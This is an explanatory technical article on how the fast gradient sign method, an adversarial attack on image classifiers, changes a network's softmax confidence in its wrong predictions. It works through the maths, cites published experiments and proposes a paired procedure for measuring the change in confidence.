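# How the Fast Gradient Sign Method Changes a Classifier's Confidence in Its Wrong Predictions

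## Softmax confidence and the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image very slightly so that a neural network classifies it worse. Inputs altered for this purpose are called adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed FGSM as a way to produce them with little computation. Most evaluations of the method count how many images the network misclassifies after the change. But a classifier also gives each answer a confidence score, and altering the image changes that score too, even when the network had already misclassified the image.

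### From logits to confidence

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class it can name. A network for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs, has 1,000 classes and so produces 1,000 logits. A logit can be negative, and a set of logits need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns the set into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

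$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k. For example, a network with three classes might output logits of 0 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0.4 for fox. The exponentials are 1, 2.46 and 1.49, their sum is 4.95, and the probabilities are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. Softmax confidence is the probability of the predicted class, so the network predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.50.

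Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits would not change any probability. For this reason, it is often useful to measure the logit margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another specified class. Here the logit for dog is 0.5 higher than the logit for fox, so dog's probability is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times fox's.

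Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the true class. It depends only on which logit is largest, so confidence in a wrong answer can rise from 0.50 to 0.99 without changing accuracy. Training usually minimises cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class y. If the animal in the example is really a fox, the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

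The table below gives invented probabilities from two models on four images. Model B is simply Model A with every logit multiplied by four.

| Image (true class) | Both models predict | Model A: cat / dog / fox | Model B: cat / dog / fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cat) | cat | 0.52 / 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 |
| 2 (dog) | dog | 0.26 / 0.57 / 0.17 | 0.04 / 0.95 / 0.01 |
| 3 (fox) | dog, wrong | 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.02 / 0.86 / 0.12 |
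| 4 (cat) | fox, wrong | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.97 |

Both models have a top-1 accuracy of 50%, and they make the same two errors. Their average confidence on those errors is 0.55 for Model A and 0.92 for Model B. Someone who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8 would reject every answer from Model A and accept every answer from Model B, including the errors. Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy differs between the models. On image 3, it is 1.20 for Model A and 2.15 for Model B.

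Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use this kind of rescaling to restore calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. They divide all of the network's logits by a single number, the temperature. This changes the confidence scores but never the predictions, so accuracy stays the same.

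In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet (a common design of deep image network) had an average confidence well above its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while the two matched closely for LeNet, a much older five-layer design. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated. A pretrained model therefore may not start out overconfident, and any claim about how an attack changes its confidence needs its confidence on clean images as a baseline. A model that is well calibrated on clean images may still be poorly calibrated under attack, because Guo and colleagues assume that the images used for tuning and testing come from the same distribution, and adversarial images do not.

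### The gradient-sign step

FGSM computes the altered image as

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and J(x, y) is the loss for that image with class label y. The gradient ∇_x J gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, as +1 or −1 (or 0 in the rare case that the rate is zero). Multiplying by ε sets how far each pixel value moves. Implementations usually clip the resulting image to keep every pixel value in the valid range.

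The fast gradient sign method ignores the sizes of the gradients because it limits the largest change to any one pixel but not the total change. To first order, a perturbation η changes the loss by the sum of η_i·g_i, where g_i is the gradient at pixel i. If every η_i must lie between −ε and ε, this sum is largest when each pixel moves the full distance ε in the direction of its own gradient, however small that gradient is. Under this approximation, the loss increases by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradients.

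Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, a linear two-class model, the step is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit. It raised the error rate of a model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the step is an approximation that relies on the loss staying close to linear over a distance of ε.

The computation needs one forward pass to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. Training uses it to find how the loss depends on the network's weights. The attack instead keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image, as TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* explains. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every pixel. Estimating them by changing one pixel value at a time would take about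 150,000 forward passes for a 224 by 224 colour image.

Changes too small to see can matter because the classifier has so many inputs. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by ε·m·n, so for a fixed ε the effect grows with the number of inputs. With n = 150,528, an assumed m of 0.01 and a change of one grey level out of 255, the logit rises by about 5.9. If the other logits don't change, the odds of that class increase by a factor of roughly 365. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude they would typically shift the logit by only around 0.015.

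Goodfellow and colleagues claim that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them because designers choose near-linear components to make training easy. As evidence, they plot the ten logits of a digit classifier for one image as ε varies. The curves are visibly piecewise linear, wrong predictions persist over wide ranges of ε, and predictions become extreme at large ε. Once a wrong class has the highest logit and that logit is rising faster than the others, a longer step in the same direction widens the margin and so raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong class.

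The size of a given ε depends on the pixel scale. On the 0 to 1 scale, one grey level of an 8-bit image is about 0.0039. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives ε on the 0 to 255 scale, so its ε = 2 is about 0.008 on the 0 to 1 scale. TensorFlow's tutorial code uses pixels from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so its ε = 0.01 equals 0.005 on the 0 to 1 scale. The best-known FGSM example, in which GoogLeNet (an ImageNet classifier) classifies a panda as a gibbon, uses ε = 0.007, which matches one grey level only after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers.

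### Targeted steps and access to the model

The formula above describes an untargeted step. It raises the loss on label y, normally the true class, and leaves open which other class benefits. A targeted step picks the class that should benefit and reverses the sign:

$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y_{target}))$$

The targeted step lowers the loss on a target class and so, to first order, raises that class's probability. Kurakin and colleagues often use the class that the network considers least likely as the target. On Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, this step cut top-1 accuracy from 78.4% to 30.8% at ε = 2 out of 255. For the untargeted step, they report a top-1 error rate of about 63% to 69% for ε between 2 and 32. The two steps reduce accuracy by similar amounts in these results, but they may affect confidence differently because that effect depends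 on the label in the loss as well as the sign of the step.

Either step requires the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so FGSM is a white-box attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. FGSM requires less than that because its formula doesn't use the training data, so anyone who downloads a pretrained ImageNet model has the access needed to attack it.

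In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from repeated queries. If they include only labels, NIST describes methods that search along the boundary between classes. The attacker can also train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and use the resulting images against the target. FGSM, a single-step attack, suits this last method fairly well. Kurakin and colleagues found that examples from single-step attacks transfer between models somewhat better than those from multi-step attacks.

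### The 2014 confidence figures

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, they reported confidence as well as error. Their main test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. A shallow softmax classifier, a single linear layer followed by softmax, had an error rate of 99.9% with an average confidence of 79.3%. In the same test, a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of 97.6%.

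A third experiment used a convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network's error rate was 87.15%, and it gave the incorrect labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the ε of 0.1 used here is not on the 0 to 1 scale.

An ε of 0.25 is very large by the standards of later work on photographs, about 32 times the ε of 2/255 at which Inception v3 already fails. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that MNIST pixels are practically binary, ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits.

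The maxout network misclassified about 1% of clean digits, so nearly all of the 89.4% were images that it classified correctly before the attack. The 97.6% is therefore its average confidence in wrong answers that the attack had just produced. There is no earlier confidence in the same wrong answers to compare it with, so these figures don't show that FGSM makes a network surer of its existing mistakes.

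A classifier's error rate under FGSM doesn't determine how confident it is in its mistakes. The paper also tested a shallow RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. FGSM gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its confidence on the mistakes averaged 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. A softmax over ten classes could not produce an average as low as 1.2%, because its largest probability is always at least 10%. Training a maxout network on FGSM examples reduced its error rate under attack to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

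Later tests on ImageNet also focus on new errors. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) ran the method on all 50,000 validation images and found that it halved the top-1 accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest ε tested, 2 out of 255. *Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50* (2025) reports a much less common result, in which accuracy stayed at 53.33% while confidence rose.

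Common test code would miss that result even where it occurs. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, the PyTorch tutorial on FGSM (Inkawhich, 2018), the attack lowers a small digit classifier's accuracy from 98.73% to 32.54% at ε = 0.25. The test loop computes only accuracy and skips any image that the network misclassifies before the attack. It therefore skips 127 of the 10,000 images, the only ones on which confidence in an existing error could have risen.

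## What one step does to confidence in a wrong answer

When a network already misclassifies an image, an FGSM step can raise or lower its confidence in the wrong answer, depending on the label in the loss and the sign of the step. With more than two classes, the outcome also depends on how the same pixel change affects the other logits. For small steps, the gradients of the logits are enough to work out each case.

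### The first-order change in confidence

Let c be the class the network predicts and y the true class. As before, z_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its probability. Each logit also has an input gradient, g_k, which lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which z_k changes as that value increases.

The loss on label y is −log p_y. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that its derivative with respect to the logit for class k is p_k − 1 if k is the label and p_k otherwise. The three-class network that mistakes the fox for a dog gives probabilities of 0.20 for cat, 0.50 for dog and 0.30 for fox. With fox as the label, the derivatives are 0.20, 0.50 and −0.70, so raising the cat or dog logit increases the loss and raising the fox logit decreases it.

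By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the sum of the input gradients, each multiplied by its derivative:

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = \sum_k p_k g_k - g_y = \bar{g} - g_y$$

Here ḡ is the average of all the input gradients, weighted by the probabilities. The gradient of log p_c is g_c − ḡ, because log p_c is the loss on label c with its sign reversed. FGSM moves the image by ε·sign(ḡ − g_y), which gives

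$$\Delta \log p_c \approx \epsilon\,(g_c - \bar{g}) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\bar{g} - g_y)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each pixel moves in the direction that lowers the true class's logit relative to the average. If the same move raises the logit of c relative to the average, the pixel adds to the network's confidence in c. Otherwise, it reduces that confidence. Confidence in the wrong answer rises when the additions total more than the reductions over the whole image.

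### How the label and the sign change the result

Suppose first that the network classifies the image correctly, so c = y. The two lists in the formula then have opposite signs at every pixel, and log p_c changes by −ε‖g_c − ḡ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. A true-label step therefore lowers confidence in the correct answer. If p_c falls below the probability of another class, the network predicts that class instead, and its softmax confidence in this wrong answer can be high.

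If the input was already misclassified, a true-label step can raise or lower confidence in the wrong answer, because the lists g_c − ḡ and ḡ − g_y may have the same sign at some pixels and opposite signs at others. To first order, the step lowers the probability of the true class, but the formula alone doesn't determine which wrong class becomes more probable.

A predicted-label step uses the predicted class c in the loss instead of the true label y. To first order, it changes log p_c by −ε‖g_c − ḡ‖₁, so confidence in the original answer falls whether or not that answer is right. If the answer is wrong, some of the lost probability may go to the true class, and the attack may correct the error.

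Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label in robustness tests because of label leaking, in which a network trained on FGSM images can classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. They believe that a single step based on the true label changes the image so simply and predictably that the network learns to recognise the change and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after an attack that used the true label but incorrectly after one that didn't. In an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale.

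The predicted-label step and the true-label step are identical on images that the network classifies correctly. They differ only on images it originally misclassifies, where the predicted-label step lowers confidence in the wrong answer and the true-label step may raise it. Both steps can be called FGSM, so two evaluations of FGSM can find opposite changes in confidence on the same mistakes.

A confidence-raising step subtracts the sign of the gradient of the predicted-label loss instead of adding it. This is a targeted step toward the class the network already predicts. To first order, it raises log p_c by ε‖g_c − ḡ‖₁, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The attacker doesn't need to know the true label.

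Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use this step defensively, to detect images unlike the network's training data. Their method, ODIN, applies the step to every image and rejects those whose confidence remains below a threshold. If an image shows something outside the network's classes, any answer is wrong, but the step still raises confidence in the network's answer. ODIN works because confidence tends to rise more for familiar images. Liang and colleagues found that, at the same initial confidence, familiar images tend to have a larger ‖g_c − ḡ‖₁ than unfamiliar ones.

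ODIN also divides the logits by a temperature, often 1,000. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and reject crops from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Thresholding ordinary softmax confidence let through 34.7% of the crops, and ODIN let through 4.3%. Part of that improvement comes from the temperature, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the step. They do show that a step can raise confidence on all images but by very different amounts.

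### With two classes, confidence in the error must rise

With only two classes, the formula gives a definite answer for a true-label step on a wrong input. The probabilities p_c and p_y sum to 1, so ḡ = p_c g_c + p_y g_y. Substituting this into the two lists gives

$$\bar{g} - g_y = p_c\,(g_c - g_y), \qquad g_c - \bar{g} = p_y\,(g_c - g_y)$$

Both lists are positive multiples of g_c − g_y, so they have the same sign at every pixel. No pixel can subtract from the confidence, and the first-order change is

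$$\Delta \log p_c \approx \epsilon\,p_y\,\lVert g_c - g_y \rVert_1$$

This is positive unless the two logits respond identically to every pixel. In a two-class model, a true-label step lowers the probability of the true class and so raises the probability of the only other class. The true-label step is therefore the same as the confidence-raising step.

To see how large the effect can be, consider an invented two-class example. A network assigns an image to the wrong class with a logit margin of 0.4 over the true class. With two classes, confidence is 1/(1 + e^−m) for a margin of m, so the confidence is 0.60. The image has 150,528 pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale, and the gradient of the margin has an average absolute value of 0.005. If the logits are linear over the step, moving every pixel value by one grey level (ε = 1/255) raises the margin by

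$$\frac{1}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.005 \approx 2.95$$

The step raises the margin to 3.35 and confidence to 0.97. The prediction stays the same, so top-1 accuracy is unchanged. The value of 0.005 is an assumption, and with half that value confidence would rise to 0.87.

The table uses the same numbers for every combination of step and answer. In each row, the original answer starts with a margin of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.60.

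| Step | Original answer | Its margin after the step | New prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label | Right | −2.55 | Wrong, 0.93 |
| True-label | Wrong | 3.35 | Wrong, 0.97 |
| Predicted-label | Right | −2.55 | Wrong, 0.93 |
| Predicted-label | Wrong | −2.55 | Right, 0.93 |
| Confidence-raising | Right | 3.35 | Right, 0.97 |
| Confidence-raising | Wrong | 3.35 | Wrong, 0.97 |

Only the confidence-raising step leaves both the right and the wrong answer unchanged, so it would be the most natural explanation if an evaluation found that confidence rose across a whole test set while accuracy stayed the same. A true-label step could also leave accuracy unchanged, but with these gradients every correct answer would need an initial margin above 2.95, or a confidence above 0.95. The step would then lower confidence in those correct answers and raise it in the errors, so average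 confidence could rise or fall. An attacker who knows the labels can also choose the sign separately for each image.

The increase in confidence depends on the starting margin as much as on the gradient, and wrong answers that start with low confidence have the most room to gain. If the wrong answer in the example had started at a confidence of 0.97, the same 2.95 rise in the margin would have increased its confidence only to 0.998.

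The example relies on adding up small effects over many pixels. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, find this argument unconvincing as an explanation of adversarial examples. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as the number of inputs grows, the original logit grows as fast as the change the attack causes, so the ratio between them stays constant. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes, and the perturbations needed to make the classifier misclassify 99% of the digits were no more noticeable on the large images.

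This is a good objection to the idea that high-resolution images are more vulnerable just because they have more pixels. It doesn't undermine the calculation above, because softmax confidence depends on the absolute size of the margin. In the case Tanay and Griffin describe, the network's clean margins would also be large, so its confidence would already be close to 1 before the attack and could rise only slightly. The worked example requires both a large total gradient and a small initial margin, and whether a real network's errors meet both conditions has to be measured.

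### With more classes, confidence in the error can fall

With three or more classes, a different wrong class can gain the probability that the true class loses. Let a_k = g_k·sign(ḡ − g_y), which is the rate at which a true-label step raises logit k as ε grows. The formula for the change in confidence then becomes

$$\Delta \log p_c \approx \epsilon \sum_{k} p_k\,(a_c - a_k)$$

Confidence in a wrong class c rises if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. The step ensures only that the true class's logit rises more slowly than this average. The loss gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the predicted class has the largest weight of any wrong class. A less probable wrong class can still affect the step's direction more if its logit is more sensitive to the pixels.

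An invented example with two pixels shows this. The network gives a probability of 0.5 to a wrong class c, 0.4 to another wrong class r and 0.1 to the true class y. The input gradients are g_c = (1, 0), g_r = (0, 3) and g_y = (0, −1), on an arbitrary pixel scale. The weighted average is

$$\bar{g} = 0.5\,(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 3) + 0.1\,(0, -1) = (0.5,\ 1.1)$$

The gradient of the true-label loss is ḡ − g_y = (0.5, 2.1), so both pixels increase. With ε = 0.2 and linear logits, the logit of c rises by 0.2, the logit of r rises by 0.6 and the logit of y falls by 0.2. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change, and then dividing by the total, gives the new probabilities:

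| Class | Before | Logit change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (wrong) | 0.50 | +0.2 | 0.43 |
| r (wrong) | 0.40 | +0.6 | 0.51 |
| y (true) | 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.06 |

The attack raises the loss and changes the network's answer from one wrong class to another, r. Accuracy stays the same, and confidence in the first wrong class falls from 0.50 to 0.43. But the network's softmax confidence, which is now its confidence in r, is 0.51, slightly higher than before. Whether confidence rose in this example depends on whether it is measured for the original class or the predicted class.

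A true-label step can lower the network's confidence in a wrong answer without changing the answer. With ε = 0.05, the network still predicts c, but its confidence falls to 0.48. With two classes, such a drop is impossible to first order.

A true-label step can even correct a mistake. Suppose a wrong class has a probability of 0.40, the true class has 0.35 and five other classes have 0.05 each. The step lowers the wrong class's logit by 0.15, leaves the true class's logit unchanged and raises the other five by 0.45 each. The true class's probability falls to about 0.322, which raises the loss as intended, but the wrong class's probability falls further, to about 0.317, so the network now predicts the true class.

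A 1,000-class network behaves much like the two-class case if c and y together have nearly all the probability, unless the other classes' logits rise very quickly. If the true class has a probability of only 0.01, driving it to zero frees just one percentage point. Any larger rise in confidence in c must come from the other wrong classes, and a true-label step doesn't guarantee that c will gain from them.

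Goodfellow and colleagues also note that in softmax regression, the linear model with many classes, a single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class. A real attack has to move all the logits with the same pixel changes, whereas an attack that could move each logit independently would raise the wrong answer's logit and lower all the others.

### Limits of the first-order formula

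The formula for log p_c is accurate near the start of the step, but it can be badly wrong over the full step even when the logits are perfectly linear. In the two-class example, it predicts that log p_c rises by 0.40 × 2.95, or about 1.18. That would multiply the confidence of 0.60 by more than three, giving a probability above 1. The calculation with margins avoids this problem because it treats only the logits as linear and then applies the softmax exactly.

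When the logits are linear in ε, log p_c is a concave function of ε, so it never rises above its initial tangent. If the first-order formula predicts a fall in confidence, confidence falls for every ε. If it predicts a rise, confidence may still fall as ε grows, even when the step is chosen to raise it. In a one-pixel example, three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and logit gradients of 1, −1 and 3. The probability-weighted average gradient is 0.4, below the first class's gradient of 1, so increasing the pixel at first raises confidence in that class, which reaches about 0.55 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 1, on the same arbitrary scale as before, it has dropped to 0.39, and the third class leads with 0.57.

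Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same risk in an experiment on CIFAR-10. They added one gradient step to random noise to make a network classify it as a chosen class. The step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They expect the success rate to fall on datasets with more classes, because the step is more likely to also raise the logit of another class.

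*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports this kind of reversal in measured confidence on CIFAR-10, where confidence drops again at larger ε. Such a reversal can occur even when the logits are linear, so a drop alone isn't evidence that they have curved.

Saturation of the softmax function causes a different problem. In a two-class model, a small rise in the margin raises confidence by that amount multiplied by p_c·p_y, a factor that shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 1. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that once limited numerical precision rounds the largest probability to exactly 1, raising the winning logit further does not change that probability. The paper illustrates this with images that a pretrained ResNet-50 classifies as a radio with a confidence of 1, even though their underlying logits can differ in strength. With standard 32-bit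 numbers, a two-class model's confidence rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17. Confidence printed to two decimal places shows as 1.00 from a margin of about 5.3.

Rounding can also distort the direction of a step. In the predicted-label loss, the derivative with respect to the winning logit is p_c − 1. If p_c has been rounded to 1, this derivative is exactly zero, and g_c drops out of the gradient. The remaining terms may be tiny, but the sign function still turns them into a full-sized step, which ignores how the pixels affect the winning class. A true-label step on a confident error keeps g_c, because the derivative for the winning wrong class is p_c. This step can still raise the margin when the displayed confidence can't rise any further.

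Clipping prevents a pixel value that is already 0 from decreasing and one that is already at the maximum from increasing. With two classes, when a step uses the true label on a misclassified input, each pixel's change either raises confidence in the wrong answer or has no effect, to first order. Clipping can therefore weaken the first-order rise but can't reverse it. With more classes, clipping can reverse the direction of the change. If the second pixel in the two-pixel example were already at its maximum, only the first would move, and confidence in c would rise from 0.50 to 0.55 instead of falling to 0.43.

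### How straight the logits are along the step

The worked examples assume that the logits change linearly over the whole step. For many networks, this is exactly true if the step is short enough. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of linear layers and ReLU units is piecewise linear. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses this to prove that FGSM works on such networks when ε is so small that no ReLU input changes sign, because the network up to the softmax layer then behaves as a single linear function. The proof doesn't show whether a useful ε, such as one grey level, is small enough for a particular image.

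Changing every pixel value in an image by one grey level produces a much longer step than changing only one value. The straight-line length of an FGSM step is ε√n for n pixel values. At ε = 1/255, or one grey level, this is about 1.5 for a 224 by 224 colour image, compared with 0.004 for a single pixel value. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this length determines how well the linear approximation holds. It studies a version of FGSM that starts from a random point near the image, and proves that the random start reduces the expected length of the total change. The paper attributes the benefit of the random start in training to this shorter step, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

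*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, including networks with many layers. Training changes the weights, however, so the proof doesn't establish that a trained image classifier is close to linear over the step.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested linearity directly on trained networks. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point on a straight line between two images where the network switches from one linear piece to another. It follows the line through the network layer by layer and calculates where each ReLU input crosses zero. Unlike sampling points along the line, this method can't miss a piece.

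The experiment compared two lines from each test image, one to an FGSM version that the network classified differently and one to a version with a random perturbation of the same size. The number of linear pieces on each line, divided by the line's length, gave a density. If the network were linear between an image and its adversarial version, the whole FGSM line would lie in a single piece.

The lines crossed many pieces, and the FGSM lines usually crossed more than the random ones. For one photograph of a bird on a poster by Sotoudeh and Thakur, the density was 212.60 along the FGSM direction, where the network's answer changed to "cat", and 129.46 along the random direction, where it stayed "bird". The table gives the FGSM density divided by the random density, as reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, with ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

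| Training method | MNIST: median (range) | CIFAR-10: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

DiffAI and PGD are training methods meant to make networks robust. PGD trains on images altered by repeated gradient steps, while DiffAI trains on calculated bounds for a whole region around each image. On CIFAR-10, density is clearly higher along FGSM lines for all three methods. The effect is weaker on MNIST, where the median ratio for DiffAI is slightly below 1.

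Sotoudeh and Thakur also conclude that robust training makes networks more linear overall. Their evidence is strong for DiffAI but mixed for PGD. Along FGSM lines, ordinary networks had a median of 3.05 times as many pieces per unit length as DiffAI networks on MNIST and 3.37 times as many on CIFAR-10. Compared with PGD networks, they had 1.48 times as many on CIFAR-10 but only 0.88 times as many on MNIST, so the PGD networks were less linear there.

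The first-order formula can still be accurate when the line crosses many pieces, because neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece along the line. The average error, weighted by the length of the pieces, was above 250%. They take this as further evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples come from networks being too linear.

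The 250% figure is less of a problem for predicting confidence than it seems. It compares whole gradients, which have one entry for every pixel value, but the change in confidence depends only on the slopes of the logits in the direction of the step. These slopes can stay similar even when the gradient changes greatly in other directions. They could also shrink along the line without changing sign, in which case the formula would overestimate the change in confidence but get its direction right.

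The experiment also included only FGSM lines that ended at an image the network classified differently from the original, so it left out wrong answers that stayed the same and became more confident. It used small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks because ExactLine took more than an hour to run on large ImageNet networks. For the ImageNet networks, the size of a predicted rise, such as from 0.60 to 0.97, needs to be checked against the network's actual confidence in the altered image.

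## How to measure the change in confidence

For a network with 1,000 classes, an evaluator can't tell from the gradients alone whether a step computed from the true label makes the network more confident in its existing mistakes. The evaluator has to measure this by comparing the network's confidence on the same images before and after the attack. Published figures often compare different sets of images or combine errors with correct answers, and either practice can hide a rise in confidence or make one appear where there is none.

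### A paired measurement

Another person could repeat the following procedure and should get the same numbers:

1. Run the network on every clean test image, with random layers such as dropout switched off, and list the images it misclassifies. This list of originally wrong inputs stays fixed, whatever the attack does to them.
2. For each image on the list, save the true class y, the predicted class c and all the logits.
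3. Attack every image on the list and save the new logits.
4. For each image, compute the change in the probability of c, the change in softmax confidence and the change in the logit margin. Note whether the label changed.
5. Repeat the attack at the same ε with random signs instead of the gradient's signs.
6. Report the average of each change with an interval, the share of images whose confidence rose, and the number of images.

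The change in the probability of c equals the change in softmax confidence as long as the network still predicts c. If the prediction changes, the two can have opposite signs, as in the earlier two-pixel example, so it is best to report images that kept their predicted label separately from those that didn't.

The random signs in step 5 provide a baseline. If they raise confidence as much as the attack does, the gradient isn't responsible for the rise. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which measures how compressing a small decision-making network alters its answers, includes a similar check. It reruns the uncompressed network with different batch sizes and row orders to count how many answers change without compression.

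A report of the logit margin should state which class the original prediction is compared with. *Sirius-Tiamat* subtracts the log-probability of the best other option from that of the original top option. This equals the difference between their logits, because softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both. The best other option may be a different class after the attack, whereas a margin over the true class always uses the same comparison. But a true-label step lowers the true class's logit, so the margin over the true class can grow even while a third class overtakes the originally predicted class c. Reporting both margins avoids mistaking that growth for a larger lead over every other class.

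The interval should cover the average before-and-after difference across images, and a paired bootstrap is a simple way to get one. It draws images from the list at random, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the list, keeping each image's before and after values together. It then averages the changes in the sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. *Sirius-Tiamat* uses this method for changes in calibration error.

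If the changes on individual images have a standard deviation of 0.2, measuring 40 images gives an interval of about ±0.06 around the average. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) tested a ResNet-50 that has an accuracy of 76.01% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so it gets 11,995 of them wrong. With that many images, the interval would be about ±0.004.

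The share of images whose label changed also needs an interval, and the Wilson interval works well for shares close to zero. If an attack changes none of the labels in a set of 100 images, the 95% Wilson interval is 0 to 3.7%.

### Equal accuracy, equal correctness and equal labels

Unchanged accuracy is not enough to determine how an attack affected individual images. The table shows three possible outcomes of an attack on the four images from the first section, with accuracy at 50% in every row.

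| | Image 1 (cat) | Image 2 (dog) | Image 3 (fox) | Image 4 (cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | cat | dog | dog, wrong | fox, wrong |
| Equal labels | cat | dog | dog, wrong | fox, wrong |
| Equal correctness, new labels | cat | dog | cat, wrong | dog, wrong |
| Equal accuracy only | cat | fox, wrong | fox | fox, wrong |

If two sets of predictions give every image the same label, they are correct on the same images and have the same accuracy. The reverse does not hold, because sets with the same accuracy can be correct on different images, and sets that are correct on the same images can give different wrong labels to the rest. Every change in softmax confidence is a change of confidence in the same answer only if the labels match on every image.

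*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of language models that write checks for hardware designs, gives formulas that separate these cases. Let N be the number of inputs, L the number that go from correct to wrong and G the number that go from wrong to correct. Then

$$\Delta A = \frac{G - L}{N}, \qquad \text{Flip} = \frac{L + G}{N}$$

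Here ΔA is the change in accuracy, and the flip rate is the share of images whose correctness changed. Accuracy stays the same whenever G = L, but the flip rate is zero only if G and L are both zero. Neither formula counts images that move from one wrong class to another. If there are D such images, the share of images whose predicted label changed is (L + G + D)/N.

Gains and losses do cancel in practice, at least in compressed language models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations of compressed models and found 145 with exactly the same accuracy as the uncompressed baseline. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes, gave p = 1.0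 because it tests only whether losses and gains differ in number. The paper warns that exact ties are more likely to occur by chance with so few questions.

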